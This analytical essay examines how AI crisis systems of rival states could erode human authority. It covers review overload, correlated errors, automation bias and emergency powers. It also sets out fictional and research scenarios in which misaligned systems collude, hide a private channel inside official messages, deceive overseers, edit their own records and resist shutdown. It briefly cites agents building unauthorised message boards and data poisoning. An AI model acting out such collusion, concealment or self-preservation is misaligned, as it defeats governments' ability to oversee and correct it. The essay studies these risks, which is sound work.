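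Other differences make the military case worse. The exchange could stop trading for everyone, but no one has the authority to stop both A and B. Exchanges also cancelled over 20,000 of the most extreme trades afterwards, but no one can undo a missile strike.

The few minutes of odd trading also left the companies themselves unchanged, so buyers who thought they were worth more than the price came back after the five-second pause. Between states, a false alarm can lead to a real threat. If System A wrongly concludes that State B is preparing to attack and State A mobilises, State B has a good reason to prepare. A pause would then give both sides time to look at evidence that has become alarming.

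A cyber conflict is probably the closest match to the flash crash. Both sides would act through software, an automated counterattack could arrive within milliseconds, and no ship would have to move. It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for an intrusion, so State B's system might retaliate against State A for one that came from a third party.

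## How decisions pass from people to systems in an emergency

A person who must approve every action can stop two systems from escalating a conflict with each other, if she can refuse. In an emergency, State A's defence minister could lose that ability while keeping her formal authority. She may have too little time, and System A selects what she reads. If two systems make the same mistake, they may seem to confirm each other, and a refusal may alarm State B. She may not regain her influence when the crisis ends.

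### Forty proposals an hour

Suppose System A sends one team 40 proposals an hour for actions that need the team's permission, such as moving a ship, jamming a radar or answering System B. A proper review takes ten minutes, so the team gets through 6 an hour, or 15%. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever proposals come in faster than people can review them.

For the other 34 proposals, the outcome depends on a rule written before the crisis. If unreviewed proposals go ahead after a set time, System A decides 85% of cases. If they lapse, System A can do much less, but this isn't necessarily safer, because proposals to pull a ship back lapse too. If they wait in a queue, 272 are waiting after eight hours, and a new one will wait another 45 hours for review.

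In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a combination of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings helped it go uncorrected.

State A could hire more reviewers. Seven teams could handle all 40 proposals, but each would see only about six an hour, so two teams might approve moves that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A single team could instead cut each review to 90 seconds, or review only six proposals chosen at random. If 2 of the 40 were dangerous, a random selection would miss both 72% of the time.

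A real command would probably let System A rank the proposals by importance and send up the top six. That is sensible if the ranking is good, since many of the 40 may be trivial and no minister approves every course change in peacetime. But System A's ranking would then determine which decisions people make.

### What the leader gets to read

Economists have studied how a boss can keep the right to decide and still lose control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call effective authority "real authority". Their model works like this:

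1. A boss and a subordinate face several projects that look alike from the outside. At least one would be very bad for each of them, so choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing.
2. The boss finds out what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Each can raise the odds by working harder.
3. If the boss finds out, she picks her favourite project.
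4. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite. On average it gives the boss a fraction *α* of what her favourite would have given her, and she accepts because she has nothing better to go on.

The subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the superior understands a case and *e* is the probability that the subordinate does. If a minister understands 15% of cases herself and her system understands 95%, the system's choice prevails in about 81% of cases, although she could legally overrule it in all of them.

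The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model approves proposals without checking them because that is her best option, not because she is lazy. If *α* is 0.9, she gets about 88% of the best possible result by accepting what she can't check, and only 15% if she acts solely on what she understands herself.

Better advice also gives a minister less reason to check it. In the model, the benefit of investigating a case herself is proportional to 1 − *αe*. With a mediocre adviser (*α* and *e* both 0.5) this is 0.75, but with the system above it is 0.145. A minister who weighs her time rationally will check a good system much less, so its rare bad recommendations are more likely to get through. A crisis also brings overload and urgency, which Aghion and Tirole list among the things that give subordinates more real authority.

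The basic model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project always leaves the boss at least somewhat better off, so accepting it is never a disaster. This assumption fits a crisis badly, and Aghion and Tirole mention the possibility of very bad decisions as a reason for the boss to keep formal authority. Their subordinate recommends the wrong project because it helps his career or saves him work. Faulty training or a badly worded order could also make an AI system's recommendations differ from what the minister wants, even though the system has no career to advance.

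The model also covers a subordinate who acts first and a boss who can stop him later, though stopping him has drawbacks. This resembles a human on the loop. The boss steps in only when the damage outweighs those drawbacks. At sea, the drawbacks could increase sharply after the first shot.

Even a perfectly loyal system has to leave out nearly all the information it has when it reports to a minister. If System B offers a wider withdrawal in return for a pause in surveillance flights, System A could report that B's government wants both navies to pull back, or that it demands an end to surveillance. Both summaries are accurate, but they would lead to very different discussions in the minister's office. System B's offer is also a summary of what its government wants. Unless someone reads the original message or telephones B's government, the minister's understanding of her rival comes from the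 two systems.

Nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear use, but Erskine and Miller point out that AI could still become "an input, or even the input" to those people's decisions.

Someone could also tamper with the information an AI system relies on. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI risks in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical electricity operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals and incident reports. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The operator, short of time and tired of alerts, accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the same bad information, so anyone who checks the advice against them may find that they agree.

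### Two alarms from one mistake

Agreement between two systems can give the minister false confidence. Suppose System A and System B both warn that a third state is about to attack the repair ship. She may distrust her own system, but she will probably find the warning convincing if her rival's system gives it too.

How convincing it should be depends on whether the systems make separate mistakes. The following numbers are illustrative. On nights like this one, an attack is coming 10% of the time. Each system detects 90% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other nights. In 1,000 such nights there would be 100 attacks and 900 nights without one:

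| | Nights with an alarm and an attack | Nights with a false alarm | Chance that an attack is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system raises the alarm | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Both do, and their errors are independent | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Both do, and one repeats 60% of the other's false alarms | 81 | 54 | 60% |

The second alarm raises the chance of an attack from 50% to 90% if the systems' errors are independent, but only to 60% if the errors are shared. A minister who assumes independence when errors are shared will therefore put the chance of a false alarm at 10% when it is 40%. Even if the systems also always detected the same real attacks, the 60% would rise only to about 63%.

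Both systems could raise the same false alarm for several reasons. They may use the same commercial satellite images or ship-tracking feed. The third state may have tried to fool both of them. Or System B may have raised its alarm because it had just received one from System A, so a log showing which system raised its alarm first would be useful.

Language models could also share mistakes because they learned similar things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. In a larger set of 349 models, where questions had more answer options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for guessing.

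The 60% in this study matches the alarm example only by coincidence. Kim and colleagues measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, while the example concerns how often one system's false alarm sets off the other. Whether to raise an alarm is a yes-or-no question, so two systems that are both wrong always agree, and the relevant measure is how often they are wrong together.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed on the same questions, which made up about 3% of each of two test sets. That is far more than would be expected from the average correlation between pairs of models. The gap remained when only one model from each provider was included, but its size is uncertain because there were only 22 such questions.

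In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this holds for crisis systems, two governments that each buy the best available model could end up with less independent systems than two that buy mediocre ones. Different brand names would not show that the systems are independent either. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can exaggerate how diverse a group of models is.

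Asking more models therefore helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different AI forecasters. It estimates that three such models are worth about 1.3 independent ones, while the standard formula gives about 1.2. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions a correct answer was outvoted. A report to the minister that mentioned only the majority view could leave out a correct warning in the same way.

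Human forecasters in the *Oracle's Fingerprint* comparison were more accurate than the best model, scoring 0.084 against 0.161 (lower is better). The paper warns that this advantage depends on people continuing to think independently, which they may stop doing as they rely more on AI.

These results all come from exams and forecasting questions. Two navies with their own radars and secretly trained models might be less likely to make the same mistakes. Human analysts who read the same reports also repeat each other's errors. Still, the studies show that agreement between two systems is weak evidence that they are right until someone has checked what they have in common.

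### Refusing what both systems recommend

Suppose the two systems agree on a mutual withdrawal and submit it as a joint proposal, which State B accepts. State A's minister thinks the plan gives away too much, but refusing could make State A look as though it wants the confrontation. This risk is an inference from how rivals read each other's behaviour, not a research finding.

The assurance game from earlier shows how it could happen. A government stands down only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will do the same. Suppose B thinks there is a 25% chance that A's government is an opportunist that would exploit a withdrawal. B is then 75% confident in A and plans to stand down. If opportunists refuse 80% of fair proposals and peaceful governments refuse 20%, a refusal by A raises B's estimate that A is an opportunist to 57%. B's confidence in A drops to 43%, so it keeps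 its navy on alert.

A's minister may have objected only to a clause about fishing boats. Before the link existed, she could have stayed silent or asked her diplomats for another draft, and B would have learned little from either. With the joint proposal, B can judge her intentions by her answer, even though she did not write the question.

The danger is smaller if refusals are common. If peaceful governments refused such proposals 60% of the time, B would remain 69% confident in A and would still stand down. A government that wants to be free to refuse in a crisis therefore has a reason to refuse or amend some joint proposals in quieter times and explain its reasons.

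Aghion and Tirole discuss the related case of a subordinate with several bosses. If the bosses decide together, he may be able to get his way by playing them off against each other. But conflict between bosses who each have a veto can make refusal more likely, and each has more reason to investigate personally. A and B are closer to this second case, since both must approve the plan. People also tend to value an offer less when it comes from an adversary, so the minister might find it easy to refuse a plan that System B helped write. The pressure to accept would probably be strongest when the public knows that both systems recommended peace.

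### How often people follow wrong advice

Ministers and officers might resist this if they could reliably spot bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice in a simple military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

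People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, these figures include changes that corrected a mistake, so they aren't error rates.

Participants who were better at the task relied less on the AI. Those who got all five practice rounds right changed their answers about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. In an unfamiliar crisis, even experienced officials might rely on AI more, as beginners do.

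*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. The rates were 8.3% and 18.2% when counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

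The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, as careful users should. They changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the results but can't prove it. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

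Both groups appeared to reject correct advice much more often, in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the study counts anyone who kept their answer as having rejected the advice, and the number of trials suggests that this includes cases where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as distrusting the algorithm. The 8.3% and 18.2% figures would also underestimate how often wrong advice overturns a correct answer, because they would include people whose first answer was already wrong.

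The experiments also probably made people look more independent than they would be in a crisis, because participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. A minister who opens a joint proposal in an emergency sees the recommendation first. Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people miss a threat because the machine stays silent. The evidence supports a real but limited risk among people with relevant training, but neither study tested ministers or senior commanders, so little can be inferred about them.

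### Petrov and the Vincennes

The best-known case of a person overruling a machine in a nuclear crisis involved Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were tense. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

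Petrov later said he had doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. If the chance of an attack that night was 0.1% before the alarm, one alarm from a system as reliable as those in the example above would have raised it to just under 1%, which is consistent with his doubts.

Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, but he had great influence because his superiors depended on his report. The minister in the A and B case could have full legal authority but little influence. Petrov also had advantages she might lack. He had one warning to judge instead of 40 proposals, and he knew roughly what a real attack should look like. The radar also worked differently from the satellites, so sunlight on clouds would not have caused false alarms in both.

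But distrusting machines isn't always safer. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment instead. Petrov and the Vincennes crew both overruled a computer, so both cases would have satisfied a rule that a human must decide, but only Petrov's ended well.

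Good decision support can improve human judgment. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, among people who had done poorly in practice rounds, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to almost 70%. There is stronger evidence from medicine. In the MASAI trial of over 100,000 women in Sweden, breast-cancer screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than standard screening and cut the reading workload by 44%. Doctors can confirm a suspected cancer with a biopsy and use the results to improve the system, but a crisis system would have few real crises to learn from. If State A acts on a warning and no attack comes, nobody may ever know whether the warning was right.

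Good design can also reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that tools do this best when they make users think critically and check the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. System A could show B's original message beside its summary and ask the duty officer for an estimate before revealing its own. Both steps would take time, which brings back the problem of the 40 proposals.

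### After the cable is repaired

Suppose State A lets System A move ships without approval on the night the cable is cut, and the repair ship fixes it two days later. Someone then has to decide to withdraw that permission, and the history of emergency powers suggests this may take much longer than two days.

In 1973, a US Senate committee found that the country had been in a declared state of emergency since 1933, and that about 470 legal provisions gave the president special powers. Congress responded with a law that ends an emergency after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran during the 1979 hostage crisis. The hostages came home in 1981, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency for more than four decades. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. The French emergency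 ended in 2017, when a new law made versions of several of its powers permanent.

The economic historian Robert Higgs called this a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that American government grew during wars and depressions and shrank afterwards, but never back to the size it would have been without them. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that emergency powers generally work this way. They have a point, since governments do give up some powers, as the United States did when it ended most of its rationing and price controls soon after the Second World War. None of this history involves AI, so applying it to System A is an analogy.

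Software could make it even harder to return decisions to people after an emergency. If a government used a system like Maven to replace a 2,000-person targeting cell with 20 people, it could change the setting back in a moment, but it would need months to find and train the reviewers required to restore the old process.

A short period without dangerous decisions is also weak evidence that a system can be left alone. If one in every 1,000 of System A's decisions is dangerous, there is an 82% chance that none of the first 200 will be. People may still take such a record as proof of safety and become less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

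*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar drift outside emergencies, drawing on existing research and interviews with 14 experts. As AI agents prove useful, the people in charge check their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. Bollinger and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, and say nobody has yet validated their framework against a confirmed case of lost control.

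People could also regain influence through experience. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a boss gets better at monitoring subordinates as she learns about their work. She may also choose to leave small matters to them and intervene only in important ones, which differs from approving everything because she lacks the time to understand it. State A's officers could learn where System A is reliable and concentrate on the rest, if the navy keeps them in the job and lets them see the results.

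The competition that pushes rivals to automate could also keep them from restoring human review after the crisis. If B lets its system keep acting without human approval, officials in A can cite that as a reason to do the same, and vice versa. Both governments might prefer to restore human control, yet each could wait for the other to go first.

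## Would rival systems combine against the governments they serve?

If neither government restores human review after the crisis, System A and System B will go on dealing with each other, and might come to prefer a bargain of their own to anything their governments want. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) imagines a similar outcome. The American government gives a computer called Colossus permanent control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link, and both governments agree. The machines are soon exchanging scientific theories too fast for anyone to follow. The leaders fear for their military secrets and cut the link. Each machine then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to stop the incoming one until the link is restored. The leaders give in, and the machines rule together.

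The leaders in Jones's story approved the contact between the systems. They had made a worse mistake earlier, when they gave up any way of taking back control of the weapons. In more recent scenarios, the systems gain power largely by giving good advice, and the deal they make with each other looks like a peace treaty.

### Two stories about Consensus-1

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. In one of its two endings, nobody slows down. By mid-2028, OpenBrain's system, Agent-5, advises most senior US officials, who nearly always follow its advice. Agent-5 and DeepCent's system are both misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with what their developers intended. The two systems want different things but secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own side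 that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm.

In 2029 the systems propose, as a way out, that a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 replace them both and work for the good of America and China. Both governments accept, under international monitoring. But Consensus-1 serves the goals of the two systems that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

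A second AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), has three strong American companies instead of one, and a misaligned system, Agent-4, that resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, allies with China's system, Deep-2, and then spreads to over a dozen governments. Many of them put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles, though neither system can break into any country's nuclear command. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre, Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3, the US government's system, which is loyal.

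The three systems work out a treaty that restricts AI development, with a new AI, again called Consensus-1, to enforce it. They also divide up outer space. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% to manage for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports all of this to the White House, which accepts. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their governments about the treaty but not about the division of space.

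China's leaders therefore approve a joint proposal without knowing what their own system gained from it. The White House knows but keeps the secret, so an honest system here protects only its own government. Decades later, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government.

These scenarios show that a path is coherent, but they are not forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that "much of this is guesswork". The 2026 scenario's main author says its events are what he considers most likely, but the most likely path can still be very improbable. A story with 20 steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, has about a 1% chance of happening. Kokotajlo finds the 2026 scenario's diplomacy a bit too fast and too optimistic, although he says similar things often happen in the exercises his group runs.

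The second Consensus-1 does not confirm the first either, because the 2026 scenario took the idea from *AI 2027* after endings without it ran into problems. The bargain holds in the 2026 scenario partly because a collapse was harder to model.

### What the systems would need

To combine against their governments, System A and System B would each need lasting goals that conflict with those of their own governments, control over something that matters, and more to gain from the plot than from loyal service. They would also need a private channel and a way to trust each other.

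A private channel is the most plausible of these, since OpenAI's agents built message boards in a software repository and on an abandoned wiki without permission. Those agents could all write to the same places, whereas two navies' systems would normally share nothing. But a crisis link would give the navies' systems a channel, and they would then only have to hide a private conversation inside the official one.

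There is much less evidence for lasting goals. The July agents mostly sought information about a scorer, which was of no use to them once the test ended. Models have protected other agents from shutdown in staged tasks, but in one study an unrelated job stopped nearly all of the sabotage. These systems disobeyed for reasons specific to the task at hand, whereas the scenarios require a system that pursues the same private aim for months, through different tasks and software updates. Persistence is plausible, since OpenAI's agents did carry a habit of leaving notes from one run to the next after training had reinforced it, but such a habit is much less than a lasting goal. A capable system with such a goal would try to hide it, as Agent-4 does, so the premise is hard to disprove.

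Trust is harder still, because the two systems would have a commitment problem of their own. Each would do best by cooperating while that was useful and betraying the other once it could win alone. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally deal with this by merging their operations so thoroughly that neither can seize power by itself. The later bargain with Elara-3 needs much more:

1. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and inspectors watch the rest.
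2. Factories spend nearly a year making chips that can run only Consensus-1.
3. Consensus-1 takes over enforcement of both the treaty and the hidden bargain.

Governments have to do most of this work themselves, which gives them months to find out what they are building. The systems must also check that Consensus-1 has the goals they agreed on, and nobody can yet do that reliably for a large neural network. If the systems learned how, people could use the same method to check the systems' own goals. *AI 2027* anticipates this problem in its other ending, where researchers discover that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to interpret a model's internals and has been hiding the method. The plot therefore depends on the systems making a major scientific advance and keeping it secret.

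A system that only advises a minister can still steer her decisions, and Agent-5 gains most of its power this way. Steering works best through small changes that each look reasonable on their own, because an order that plainly harmed State A would give someone a reason to check.

Whether a plot is worth joining depends on its chance of success. Suppose that, by a system's own goals, loyal service is worth *s*, a successful plot is worth *w*, and a failed one is worth nothing. If *q* is the chance of success, joining is the better choice when *qw* > *s*. The risk that the other system reports the plot lowers *q*. If a plan would work half the time when the other system stays silent, and that system stays silent one time in five, *q* is 10%, so success must be worth more than ten times as much as loyal service to justify joining.

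Agent-4 and Deep-2 also put their chance of a takeover at 10%, and they decide to bargain. They are willing to take large risks because they expect the improving American system to make them irrelevant, which leaves them little to gain from loyalty. A government that replaced its crisis system every year could unintentionally lower *s* in the same way, though this matters only if the system has goals that outlast its job.

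The five premises aren't independent. A more capable system would probably be better at hiding messages, checking a partner and winning officials' confidence, so several premises could become true together. The chance that all five hold could therefore be higher than the roughly 3% implied by treating each as an independent even chance. Today's systems appear to fall short on trust and lasting goals, which is better protection than any lack of a channel between them.

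### Rivals as guards

Systems with different goals might protect people by exposing each other. In the 2026 scenario, the US government makes Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other for a week, running hundreds of tests and searching each other's memories for signs of deception. According to the scenario, an honest system has an advantage because a false story contains inconsistencies and because people will support the honest system once they identify it. But Agent-4 has already edited its own records, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious moments. The human scientists can't interpret the results with confidence. The government shuts Agent-4 down only because it seems more likely than not to be misaligned.

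Eric Drexler argued more generally, in a 2019 report, that people can prevent AI systems from colluding, and his 2022 post on the subject started a long debate. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument, describing an arrangement in which some systems propose plans, others compete to find faults in them, and people choose. No single system has to be trustworthy, he argues, because any one critic can expose a bad plan. He expects collusion to become harder as the number and variety of systems increase, and as the designer restricts what they can say to each other.

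If each system has an independent 10% chance of exposing a plot, the plot would stay secret 81% of the time with two systems and 12% of the time with 20. Twenty copies of one model would behave more like a single system, so their plot could stay secret nearly 90% of the time.

Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier. The link between A and B would meet most of them:

| Condition that helps collusion | The link between A and B |
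|---|---|
| Few participants | Yes, only two |
| The plot survives if one participant refuses | No, either system could expose it |
| Similar histories and goals | Partly, since they learned from much of the same text but have opposing orders |
| Free communication | Yes, unless the governments limit the messages |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Yes, for ship movements |
| Each side knows that all this is true | Probably |

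Drexler's argument works better inside one government than across rival ones. State A can choose varied models, restrict their contact and give each one only the information it needs. Drexler also suggests using fixed models that treat each problem as new, so that they can't build a relationship. But System A has to remember what System B promised yesterday, and nobody can redesign both systems. State A could surround its own system with independent critics, and any secret bargain with System B would then have to get past all of them.

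Drexler's opponents doubt that such obstacles would stop systems far more intelligent than their designers. If 20 of them could all do better by cooperating, they would probably find a way. Without exchanging messages, each might predict how the others reason, then cooperate with those likely to reciprocate. Different goals would not prevent cooperation either, since two systems that want completely different futures may both prefer tossing a coin for control to letting people switch them off.

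Drexler replies that dismissing a promising approach would require something close to a theorem, and that general claims about clever entities don't provide one. He also objects to picturing every powerful AI as a single mind with plans for the world. Much of the work he has in mind consists of answering questions, which systems without such plans could do.

Some of his supporters take a middle position, which seems the most convincing. They accept his argument for large, carefully designed groups, but think two systems in an unconstrained contest would almost certainly collude if they became capable enough. A crisis link would be closer to the two-system contest. But for now, AI agents still have trouble treating each other as lasting peers, and nobody has shown that they can predict each other well enough to collude without communicating.

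Rivalry has another weakness that has little to do with how intelligent the systems are. Detecting a deception helps only if the government that learns of it wants its rival to know. If System A discovered that System B was deceiving State B, State A might prefer to keep quiet and profit from the deception, as the White House does in the 2026 scenario.

### Losing control without a plot

Other researchers think people could lose control even if no systems conspired. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021) describes processes that lead to the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away.

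In one of Critch's stories, two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it is attacked. In the first version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the second, people monitor the systems' output but have public orders to retaliate if an attack appears to be under way. In both versions, one system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. More reliable detectors would reduce the danger, but Critch also blames the practice of answering threats with threats. In this scenario, a human in the loop would add little protection if her orders already dictated her response.

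In another of Critch's stories, companies automate their management to avoid falling behind competitors. They then trade mostly with each other, until neither their boards nor governments can stop them. Critch changes which jobs disappear first and how banks respond, but competition leads to the same ending each time.

Critics objected that the machines in this story must already be failing their owners. A loyal automated chief executive would warn its board, and the boards could agree to slow down. Critch answered that the boards themselves might have told their systems to stop checking in. Meetings slow a company down, so a board could hear the warning and still order the system to carry on because its competitors were doing the same. Much of the disagreement is about how easily the boards could agree to slow down. A deal between two governments would involve fewer parties than one across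 a whole industry, but no court could enforce it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower and broader loss of human influence in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer employees, and a government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics, which would make the change harder to reverse. All of this could happen without AI systems seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent and even lead to human extinction.

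This is an argument about the future, not a measurement. In security, the equivalent change would be that armed forces no longer needed many people who could refuse an order. A government that replaced most of its targeting staff with software would also lose most of the people who might have objected to a target. It would save money and time, and no single step would look like a surrender of control.

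The most detailed criticism is that this process would leave some people in charge. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that most citizens could lose influence, but asks how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose theirs if their systems were aligned. They would still own the wealth and hold the offices. Truthful AI advisers could warn them, and a few dozen people who deal with each other repeatedly should be able to agree on limits. The author guesses that a world where alignment is solved and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also sees nothing wrong with leaving decisions to AI systems that really are aligned, since they might decide better than people.

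Defenders of the gradual account answer that institutions, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI systems. A system could be perfectly aligned with a ministry or a company and still work against people, because these institutions serve people less faithfully than they appear to. But this answer creates a problem for the original argument, which says that AI would erode a link between institutions and people that works fairly well today. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that if the existing link is weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume, everything they build on it needs to be reconsidered. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) identifies another assumption that gradual scenarios share, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A frightening accident or a war could break that pattern, for better or worse.

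Even the critics' version is worrying for State A. If its elected minister loses influence to a handful of officials and contractors who set System A's objectives, people still control the system, but effective authority has shifted away from the minister who formally holds it.

### How to tell which account is right

A government could test for conspiracy directly by sending its own system a forged offer from the rival's system, such as a proposal that both hide part of a joint plan. If System A reported all 300 such offers, the true rate of concealment under those conditions would probably be below 1%. The result would mean little if System A had recognised the test. Finding the same hidden aim in different tasks and after several updates would strongly support the conspiracy account, as would showing that two separately trained systems could verify each other's promises.

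Researchers could test Drexler's view by having some AI systems plant a flaw in a plan. A varied set of AI critics, which might gain by hiding the flaw, would then review the plan, and researchers would repeat the test with stronger models. Drexler's case would look much better if the critics kept exposing the flaw as all the systems improved. If the critics increasingly stayed silent together, that would be evidence for his opponents, who currently have none.

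Researchers could test Critch's account by putting systems that reliably obey their users when tested alone into a simulated contest between governments. If the contest still produced results that neither government wanted, and swapping models made little difference, the structure of the contest would be the likely cause. If making the systems more obedient fixed the problem, his critics would be right to blame the individual systems.

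Gradual disempowerment would be the hardest to recognise, because each year might look like a small improvement on the last. Fewer reviewers and fewer overruled recommendations would fit the theory, but they would also fit a system that had simply improved. A government's attempt to take decisions back would provide better evidence. If its leaders succeeded, the theory would lose support. If a small group that ran the system blocked them, that would point to concentrated human power. Kulveit and colleagues' account would gain the most support if even that group wanted to change course and couldn't.

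## Rules that reserve security decisions for people

Governments can reserve some decisions for people without first settling which of those accounts is right. A reserved decision is one that, by rule, only a human may take. The clearest examples concern nuclear weapons, and most are political promises that no court could enforce.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to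 Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’*. The promise is one sentence in a summary of a conversation, with no definition of human control and no way to check whether either country keeps it.

Congress put something similar into law a month later. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons takes "positive human actions". This is weaker than a ban because it sets no penalty and withholds no money, whereas a bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on autonomous nuclear launches. The act also covers only what happens after the president decides, so an AI system could write everything the president reads beforehand without violating it.

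The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, is broader. In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, and urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is not binding. It passed in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

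None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from the Singapore think tank RSIS, gives most of their reasons. The United States, Britain and France voted against it because the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command. Russia voted no because it wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter first. Israel and North Korea also voted no. China, Pakistan and India abstained. China's reasons were similar to those of the Western powers, while Pakistan thought the text overlooked some risks and the differences between nuclear states.

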